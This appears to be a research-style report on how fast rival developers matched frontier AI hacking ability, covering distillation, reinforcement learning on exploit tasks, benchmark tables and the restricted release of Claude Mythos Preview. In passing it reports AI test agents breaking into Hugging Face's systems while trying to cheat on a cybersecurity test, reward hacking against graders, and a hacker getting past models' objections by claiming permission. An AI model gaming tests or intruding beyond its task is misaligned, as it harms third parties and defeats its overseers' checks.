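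Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the effect of distillation is oversold. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. In his account, training on a teacher model's transcripts enables a student model to solve some tasks, and reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts then produces most of the improvement. DeepSeek showed with an experimental version of R1 that the initial transcripts are optional, although training without them was less efficient. Beren also thinks that Chinese companies could buy worked solutions from human experts, as American companies do, and that they distil because it is cheaper.

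CNAS, by contrast, takes the small size of China's industry for expert-written data as a sign that Chinese companies depend on American models. Both readings could be right about different periods. A company that lost access to those models tomorrow would be short of data, but probably less so a year later. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from Interconnected, a different newsletter with a similar name, predicts a "temporary setback" for some companies, mostly the independent ones.

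Lambert thinks that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. This suggests that Fable's outputs were not what made Kimi K3 strong, though it does not rule out the American claim that Moonshot collected them and used some late in training.

Z.ai's models are a useful comparison if the agencies are right that it was distilling GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5 and was only at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. GLM-5.3, released in August, about four months after GPT-5.5, scored just below it on Epoch AI's cyber index. This is what one would expect if distillation worked but took time. However, Z.ai might have reached that level through its own training, and two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

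SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's general index that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. The American agencies say Chinese companies were distilling heavily while the gap grew. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own engineering.

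### Could blocked outputs explain weak hacking skills?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes a more specific test. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see plenty of programming but very little exploit-building, and should be strong in general but weak at exploits. Kimi K3 fits this pattern well, since it was close to the best American models on general tests but built no complete exploits in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI.

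Other explanations fit the result too. Most closed-weight models that were public in the spring had also built no complete exploits, and nobody attributes their weakness to distillation. Moonshot may have put its effort into skills that customers pay for. CNAS concedes that uneven abilities in Chinese models generally could come from distillation or from a company's priorities, and that outsiders cannot tell which.

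GLM-5.2 fits the theory less well. The agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability. If blocked outputs were the main obstacle, its lag should have been longer in cyber.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed Kimi K3 by little more than three months. It matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges even though Moonshot had cut back its hacking skills. According to Maier, Moonshot says the new model received much more reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. If Anthropic's filters had limited Kimi K3's ability to carry out sustained attacks, Moonshot quickly made up the difference.

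The ranges did not test exploit-building, so the theory could still hold for that skill. For network attacks, filters may block too little to matter. Much of the work in such an attack is reading files, writing scripts, interpreting errors and trying again, and a model can learn all of this from ordinary programming transcripts. A student could therefore get better at hacking through distillation without training on any examples of a teacher's attacks. This is only a plausible guess. A controlled experiment could test it by training two copies of a student on the same programming transcripts and adding hacking transcripts for only one.

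### From exchanges to months

The accusers count exchanges, accounts and tokens, but neither side of the dispute has given a figure for how many months those outputs save. The length of a cyber lead depends on that figure. In their summary, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation makes development timelines "significantly shorter". Interconnects doubts that the effect on the lag would be easy to detect. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, also acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a campaign.

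Measuring the effect of distilled data directly would require training the same model twice, once with the data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier, and analysts would need data that only the accused companies have.

Epoch AI's guess about computing offers a rough way to get a figure. Suppose that distillation reduces the computing a company needs by a factor of s, and that the frontier's effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows by a factor of g each year. The time saved is then

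months saved = 12 × log s / log g

If s is 3 and g is 10, distillation saves 5.7 months. If g is 5, it saves 8.2 months. Both values of g are illustrative assumptions, and 3 is one reading of "several times". The results are probably too high, because a company without a teacher would buy data, generate its own or distil another company's open-weight model. On Beren's view, the saving would be much smaller, perhaps a few weeks for a company that had prepared. A saving of anywhere from a few weeks to about six months is plausible on this evidence. At the upper end, distillation would have roughly halved a lag of close to a year.

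A developer can distil only a model that it can query, so a government that kept its best model secret would prevent rivals from distilling it. The benefit would last only until another company sold access to a similar model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as strong on Epoch AI's cyber index.

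## What developers report about training cyber skill quickly

A follower can also improve its model's hacking skills without a teacher model, by having its own model practise. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days after Kimi K3. Neither company trained a new base model. Both attribute the improvement to post-training and report large gains in building exploits.

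### Practice that a program can mark

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Hacking suits this method because success is often easy to check without a person reading the attempt or a stronger model supplying the answer. A program can check whether an input crashes the target, or whether the model has found a random value that testers hid where only a successful intruder could read it.

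Let the reward R be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let b be the model's average reward on the task. After an attempt y at task x, a standard method changes the weights θ in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely. Training makes attempts more likely if they did better than average and less likely if they did worse. If the model succeeds with probability p, then b equals p and the average size of R − b is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.02 when it succeeds 1% of the time. It is zero when the model always fails, so the model learns nothing from a task it never completes unless the program also gives credit for partial progress.

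A follower therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally and a large supply of tasks near the limit of its ability. Much of the model's initial ability comes from good general coding skill. Distilled transcripts can also help, which fits Beren's view that they mainly help a model get started.

Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's work. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and used its verdicts only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Without such checks, a model can learn to exploit faults in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

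Long tasks are also harder to train on because some attempts take far longer than others. Z.ai trained on attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish. It also split long records into compacted segments so the model could learn from work too long to process in one piece.

Developers can also build a model that specializes in security. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's security laboratory generated security data, continued a model's pretraining on it, and then trained the model further with worked examples and reinforcement learning.

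### Knowing what is possible

Followers also save time because the leader has shown that a result is possible. If one of ten approaches works and a company tries them in random order, it will test 5.5 on average, including the one that works. A follower that knows the right approach needs to test only that one. Usually it knows only that something worked, but even that justifies spending more on a line of research it might otherwise have dropped.

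Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched after the first runner did it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

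These savings have limits. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the research. It adds that even a follower who understood a new method instantly would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. Post-training an existing base model can shorten that training time. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes base training on 27 trillion tokens for an earlier model in the series, and the company did not have to repeat base training for GLM-5.3.

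The 59 days between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 only approximate how long the post-training took, because Z.ai already had the base model and could have started before it released GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.3's scores

Z.ai published these results in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The ExploitGym rows count completed exploits out of 869 tasks:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
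| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The model card labels the Anthropic column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute the same figures to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. The exploit scores are so high that they probably come from the version without safeguards. If they instead come from Fable 5 and its filters blocked some attempts, the real gap is wider than the table suggests.

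GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym but far behind it on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These results are compatible because the tests measure different stages of an attack. In CyberGym, the model has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw in a program, which corresponds roughly to the second of ExploitBench's five tiers. Most of the credit in ExploitBench, and all of it in ExploitGym, is for later steps in the attack.

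CyberGym also no longer separates strong models well. GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5 are 7 percentage points apart on CyberGym but 54 apart on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 by about ten of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce in a single run. A high score also does not mean that a model discovers new flaws at the same rate. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites the CyberGym paper's finding that 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities after people checked them.

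The two tests give different lags. Mythos 5 was 66 days old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which tied it on CyberGym, so the lag on that test is about two months, or longer if an earlier closed model had already reached that level. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored just below the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview and well above GPT-5.5. Counting from Mythos Preview gives a lag of 4.2 months, though Z.ai and CAISI did not test under identical conditions.

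Extra time helped Mythos 5 more than GLM-5.3. When the limit on ExploitGym rose from two hours to six, Mythos 5 completed 66 more tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 25 more. These hours are clock time adjusted for each model's usual output speed, which Z.ai set at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours GLM-5.3 could write up to 828,000 tokens, about as many as Kimi K3 could in six. It is therefore fairer to compare GLM-5.3's 105 tasks in two hours with Kimi K3's 70 in six than with its 36 in two.

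### Whether Z.ai meant to train a hacker

Z.ai calls the new ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that Z.ai set out to make the model better at finding flaws and did not expect it to improve so much at building exploits.

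Part of the gain probably came from better general agent skills. GLM-5.3's score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of long computing tasks, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%, while its factual knowledge remained well below that of other leading models. Both results fit post-training, which is better at teaching a model to use what it knows than at teaching it new facts.

American agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5, so GLM-5.3 does not prove that a follower can make such gains without learning from a stronger model. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry had already suspected distillation in GLM-5.2. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from practice alone.

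### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the version Moonshot kept

Moonshot gives a similar account of how its model learned to hack. According to Maier, the company saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as it scaled up post-training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material and tasks from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

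It then measured the effect on its own unpublished test, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin gives two further scores for comparison:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
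| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, which could be due to chance. The rise from 7 to 17 is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore remained after Moonshot's filtering, though the filtering's exact effect is uncertain.

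These scores roughly indicate how many months ahead of its public model a company's private model can be. The released version solved ten more tasks than Kimi K3 after 99 days, so two more tasks would take about three weeks at that pace. Measuring progress in odds instead of tasks gives about five weeks, because gains are harder near the top of a scale. Both estimates are short compared with a lag of four to seven months. But Moonshot was not trying to build the best hacking model it could. A company that added security tasks instead of removing them might have a private model much further ahead of its public one.

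DeepSeek's score also shows that one company's restraint can achieve little. V4.1-Flash is also open-weight, and it scored slightly higher on Moonshot's test than the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released.

### How far the companies' figures can be trusted

The most reliable figures compare two versions of one company's model under the same conditions. Moonshot's comparison with and without the data removal does this, although nobody else can repeat it without the test and the unreleased version. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Claude Code, but its notes do not describe ExploitBench runs for the other models. The score it lists for Kimi K3 is the same 32.2% that UK AISI and CAISI published, so Z.ai probably copied it. If so, some of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 could come from the harness.

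*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can also raise its scores on public tests by building practice environments that closely resemble the tasks. With agents building the environments, this could happen unintentionally. Z.ai did take some precautions against cheating during its tests, removing the version history from CyberGym's programs and limiting the model to a short list of websites.

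Independent tests confirm that the models became strong quickly. Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 within a few points of the April frontier, and AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges. The tests can't show why the models improved so quickly, and neither developer has published how much computing it used or exactly what it trained on.

### The dispute over releasing the weights

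Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled conditions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August under a more restrictive licence than GLM-5.2's (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The smallest practical version needs 217 GB, which is too much for an ordinary personal computer but not for a company or a government.

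Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, objected in *The Defender's Window* before the weights came out. He wrote that OpenAI had begun limiting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders earlier in the year, and that other companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind. He expected the open-weight model due at the end of August to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and the essay recommends OpenAI's security products, but his account of the lag agrees with what independent testers had found.

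Z.ai replied to this kind of criticism by saying that it wants maintainers of open-source software and small security teams to have advanced tools, not only the partners of a few closed-model companies. Hugging Face had a practical reason to agree, because American models refused to help it investigate when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems in July, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, which had completed none of the test's 41 exploits in July. Kimi K3's result is therefore weak evidence about GLM-5.3, though some commentators thought the alarm exaggerated because of it. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from Firefox's published security fixes. Z.ai's two weeks could help its partners prepare but did little to lengthen the lag, and the company acknowledged that it could not control the model after release.

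For future releases, Moonshot aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. It also said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Because the limit is relative to the frontier, Moonshot could release stronger open-weight models as closed models improve.

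Chinese law might become stricter than the companies' own rules. In October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered model weights, the public lag could lengthen while Chinese agencies kept access to everything Chinese companies built.

### Computing power and export controls

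Computing power is the main reason to expect the lag to grow. Epoch AI concluded in an April analysis that followers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably could not fully make up the difference. Better methods don't help followers much, because leaders can copy the ideas they publish, just as followers copy the leaders' ideas. Leaders can also test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

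American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, and Chinese companies cannot yet make equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

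Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips, so these figures do not translate directly into a wider gap between AI companies. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that export controls made computing about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these estimates would give Chinese companies roughly a sixth as much computing power as American ones. The group expects the gap to stay about the same size through 2027.

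A shortage of computing power may also hold back a specialist less than a company that wants to lead in every skill. Epoch AI found that distillation saves far more computing power when a developer wants only a narrow skill. The same may be true of practice on hacking tasks, though nobody has published the cost of such a programme for a frontier model.

### Whether followers are getting faster

Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models have been catching up faster. They divide recent AI progress into periods that each begin with a major advance, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each period. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning period. In the agent period, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, or six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues describe the catch-up time as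 halving with each period, but a drop from 8.5 months to six is well short of a halving, and the trend is based on only three periods.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that delays for safety testing are not new, in response to the possible objection that closed models now look easier to catch because their developers spend longer on safety tests before release. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, whereas OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it.

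Other measurements show less change. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges after four and a half months, faster than Amodei's estimate, though the ranges did not test exploit-building.

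### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A leader could also pull ahead by using its best models to do AI research. Epoch AI judged in April that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Suppose a rival improves by q points a month, and the frontier was improving by r points a month when it passed the rival's present level. Each month the lag then changes by

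1 − q / r

If the leader and the rival both improve by 2 points a month, the lag stays the same. If AI raises the leader's pace to 2.5 points and the rival stays at 2, the lag grows by a fifth of a month every month, or 2.4 months a year. The published lag would not show this at once, because r refers to the frontier's past pace. With a lag of five months, a speed-up that began in July would first affect the figure in December. So the leaders could already be pulling away in late 2026 even if the published lag is stable.

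The rival would get its own speed-up about one lag later, once its models were good enough. It would benefit as much as the leader only if it had enough computing power to run as many AI researchers and all their experiments.

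## How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a company holding back a cyber capability. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said it would not sell the model to the public. Rivals' later releases show how long they took to produce something similar.

### The announcement and the partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the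 core of the software on most servers, to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the flaws in these three examples by the time of the announcement.

Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

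Anthropic's main worry was the model's skill at building exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and join those parts into a complete attack. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The company was having frequent outages at the time, so both reasons may have played a part in limiting access. Either way, most attackers could not use the model.

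Anthropic loosened the restriction in steps. On 2 June it gave access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. A week later it released the model's successor for general use as Fable 5, but gave Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. In October it opened three tiers of access that security teams could apply for. The public could therefore use the successor for general work from June, but Anthropic still chose who could use it for hacking.

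### What people expected in April

Axios' *Anthropic withholds Mythos model* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months. It also reports that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China would have a version in five or six months and that an open-source one would follow within a year or two. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic expected many other developers to reach this level within six to 12 months.

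OpenAI caught up in about three months, sooner than Graham's range. Lindner was nearly right about China, since Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro six and a half months after the announcement. His forecast for open models was too late, perhaps because he expected China's first version to stay private, but Moonshot published the weights within two weeks of launch. Anthropic's June forecast is harder to score, because it concerned "many" companies and the earliest date in its range had only just arrived in December.

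### The dispute over GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Sceptics soon pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. They concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a test range, in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's result in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But that evaluation used an earlier checkpoint than the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI found that the newer checkpoint completed the range twice as often. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial systems, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint therefore outscored GPT-5.5, but ten attempts per range are too few to settle which model was better.

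Some other comparisons used tests that were too easy to show a gap between the models. AISI's narrow tasks include six that would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench, which left more room for scores to differ.

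In June, Epoch AI used its cyber index to compare both models with the trend in frontier scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain. Much of that lead came from a few tests of exploit-building and long attacks, the skills that had worried Anthropic.

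A rival that is also ahead of trend can catch up with a model seven months ahead in less than seven months. In April, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend would have reached in early November. GPT-5.5 reached a score that the trend would have reached in late July, which put OpenAI three months ahead. If OpenAI had kept that lead over the trend, it would have matched Mythos Preview in early August, four months after the announcement, but it did so about a month earlier.

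### When each rival caught up

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) dates GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Sol scored 19 points higher on ExploitBench in Z.ai's August comparison than Mythos Preview had in CAISI's test. The two tests may have been set up differently, but probably not differently enough to explain so large a gap.

It is less clear how GPT-5.6 Sol compared with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Penligent, a security vendor, noted that no public, independent evaluation had tested both models on the same full set of tasks, and judged Mythos 5 to be ahead at complete exploits. In Z.ai's figures, Mythos 5 is slightly ahead on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead on ExploitGym. By October, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had the same score on Epoch AI's cyber index.

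Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In July, the best ones AISI had tested still only matched the closed models from February. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

| Rival | Available | Time after 7 April | Compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days | About level on capture-the-flag tasks, well behind in building exploits |
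| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 3.1 months | Ahead in building exploits |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights on 28 August | 4.7 months | Slightly behind in building exploits |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights by 5 November | 7 months | Probably at least level in network attacks |

The last comparison is indirect because it relies on the match with Mythos 5. In exploit-building, the skill that prompted the restriction, Anthropic's lead lasted about three months over OpenAI's public models and nearly five months or more over models that anyone could download.

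### The weeks before the announcement

Anthropic says in the model's system card, a technical and safety report, that an early version became available for internal use on 24 February, 42 days before the 7 April announcement. Staff first spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage the company's own systems, a check Anthropic had never done before. The estimate by Cloutier and colleagues would put the end of training around 15 February.

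Anthropic's staff probably had sole use of the model for at most about three of the six weeks, because many partners had already used it for several weeks by the time of the announcement. The public also learned of the model early. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that Fortune first reported its development after Anthropic left details in a database that anyone could open.

The February version may also have been weaker than the one partners had in April. Epoch AI describes an early checkpoint as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. If that was the version of 24 February, Anthropic had this ability 58 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had GPT-5.5 in-house for some unknown time before release. If that was 42 days, as it was for Mythos Preview, the gap between the companies was 16 days.

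The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 254 days, or more than eight months, after 24 February. This is the longest lead these dates can support, and it probably overstates Anthropic's lead because the count starts with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and ignores the time Moonshot had its own model before publishing it.

In July, OpenAI revealed more about an unreleased model. Epoch AI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, chaining together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems. OpenAI therefore had a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of Sol's release.

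### What defenders did with the time

Supporters of the restriction can point to how many flaws defenders found. Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* reports that roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month, and that several partners found them more than ten times as fast as before. Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, though the company was also using OpenAI's models.

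The number of published vulnerabilities also rose. Epoch AI counts the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations, mostly large software and hardware makers, publish each month. The highest monthly count before the announcement was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

Mythos Preview was not the only cause of the rise. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* shows that a similar count was already climbing in February. Anthropic's staff got the model only at the end of that month, so it can hardly explain the start of the rise. Opus 4.6, which was already available to the public, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Epoch AI adds that Glasswing greatly increased spending on the search for flaws, and that older models might have found many of the same ones with the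 same money.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. The blogger Ottenheimer pointed out that Anthropic's progress report of 22 May listed 530 vulnerabilities disclosed and 75 patched. Anthropic explained that it was early in the usual 90 days for maintainers to respond, that some fixes appear without a public notice, and that maintainers were already overloaded. Ottenheimer replied that this explains why fixes arrive late, but not why Anthropic didn't send a fix with every report. In June, Anthropic said that many partners were using the model to write patches, and that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck.

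Lindner had made a similar objection in April, saying that companies already leave many known flaws unfixed and that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. That figure is weak evidence about Glasswing because it dates from the day the programme was announced. His more general point is that a head start helps companies less when they are slow to use it.

All of these figures measure what defenders gained from having the model, which they would also have gained if Anthropic had sold it to everyone. The added benefit of the restriction was to keep the model from attackers while defenders worked. The size of that benefit depends on how many attacks the restriction prevented, which nobody has measured.

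### Whether older models could have found the same flaws

The security company AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. If so, attackers did not need Mythos Preview to find them, and restricting the model protected less than Anthropic suggested. But the replication may be weaker than it sounds. According to a commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, AISLE's follow-up found a fairly simple flaw in the FreeBSD operating system but not the more complex one in OpenBSD.

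The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, used the model on Firefox and rated it as highly as elite human researchers. These results are compatible if the earlier tools had already found most of the flaws in curl.

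The evidence from AISLE and curl concerns finding flaws, while Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it could exploit them. Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) treats the difference between finding and exploiting flaws as an advantage for defenders, though it should shrink as stronger models become public. On this view, the restriction was useful even if older models could find the same flaws, because it kept attackers from getting the more dangerous ability to exploit flaws while defenders used the easier skill of finding them.

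Glasswing helped some defenders more than others. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it sensible to give the largest vendors access first, but warns about software that is less like the model's training data, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. In June, Anthropic brought in more organisations from power, water and healthcare. They had at most 37 days with the model before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with at least 93 for the first partners. They had at most 87 days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, compared with at least 143 for the first partners.

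### The argument that open models made the debate moot

Uren (2026) argued on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He agreed with a warning that week from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He wrote that open-weight models were already extremely useful to attackers and that anyone could easily remove their safeguards.

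Uren's main example was a young man in Ethiopia with limited skill who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He got past the models' few objections by saying he had permission. Uren thought a hacker could by then do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

The example supports Uren's claim that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. It does not show that restricting Mythos Preview was pointless, because no open-weight model could yet match its ability to build exploits. A month later, Kimi K3 still completed no exploits on ExploitBench. Uren accepted that attackers could not yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. He was early by about two months if GLM-5.3 counts as the first close match, or about four if the first match is dated to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

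Uren wanted governments to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans and more on securing computer systems. The US government had at one point taken the other approach, issuing an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But restricting a model and securing systems can go together, as they did in Glasswing. The disagreement is over whether a delay of a few months justifies denying the model to defenders outside the programme.

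### Why OpenAI's catch-up says little about a rival state

OpenAI was already finalising its own model when Anthropic made its announcement on 7 April, so the 16-day gap shows how close the two companies were, not how quickly a rival can copy a new capability. OpenAI also has far more computing power than Chinese developers. The dates for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are therefore a better guide to how long a foreign state would take to catch up, although a state might have a stronger model that it has not released.

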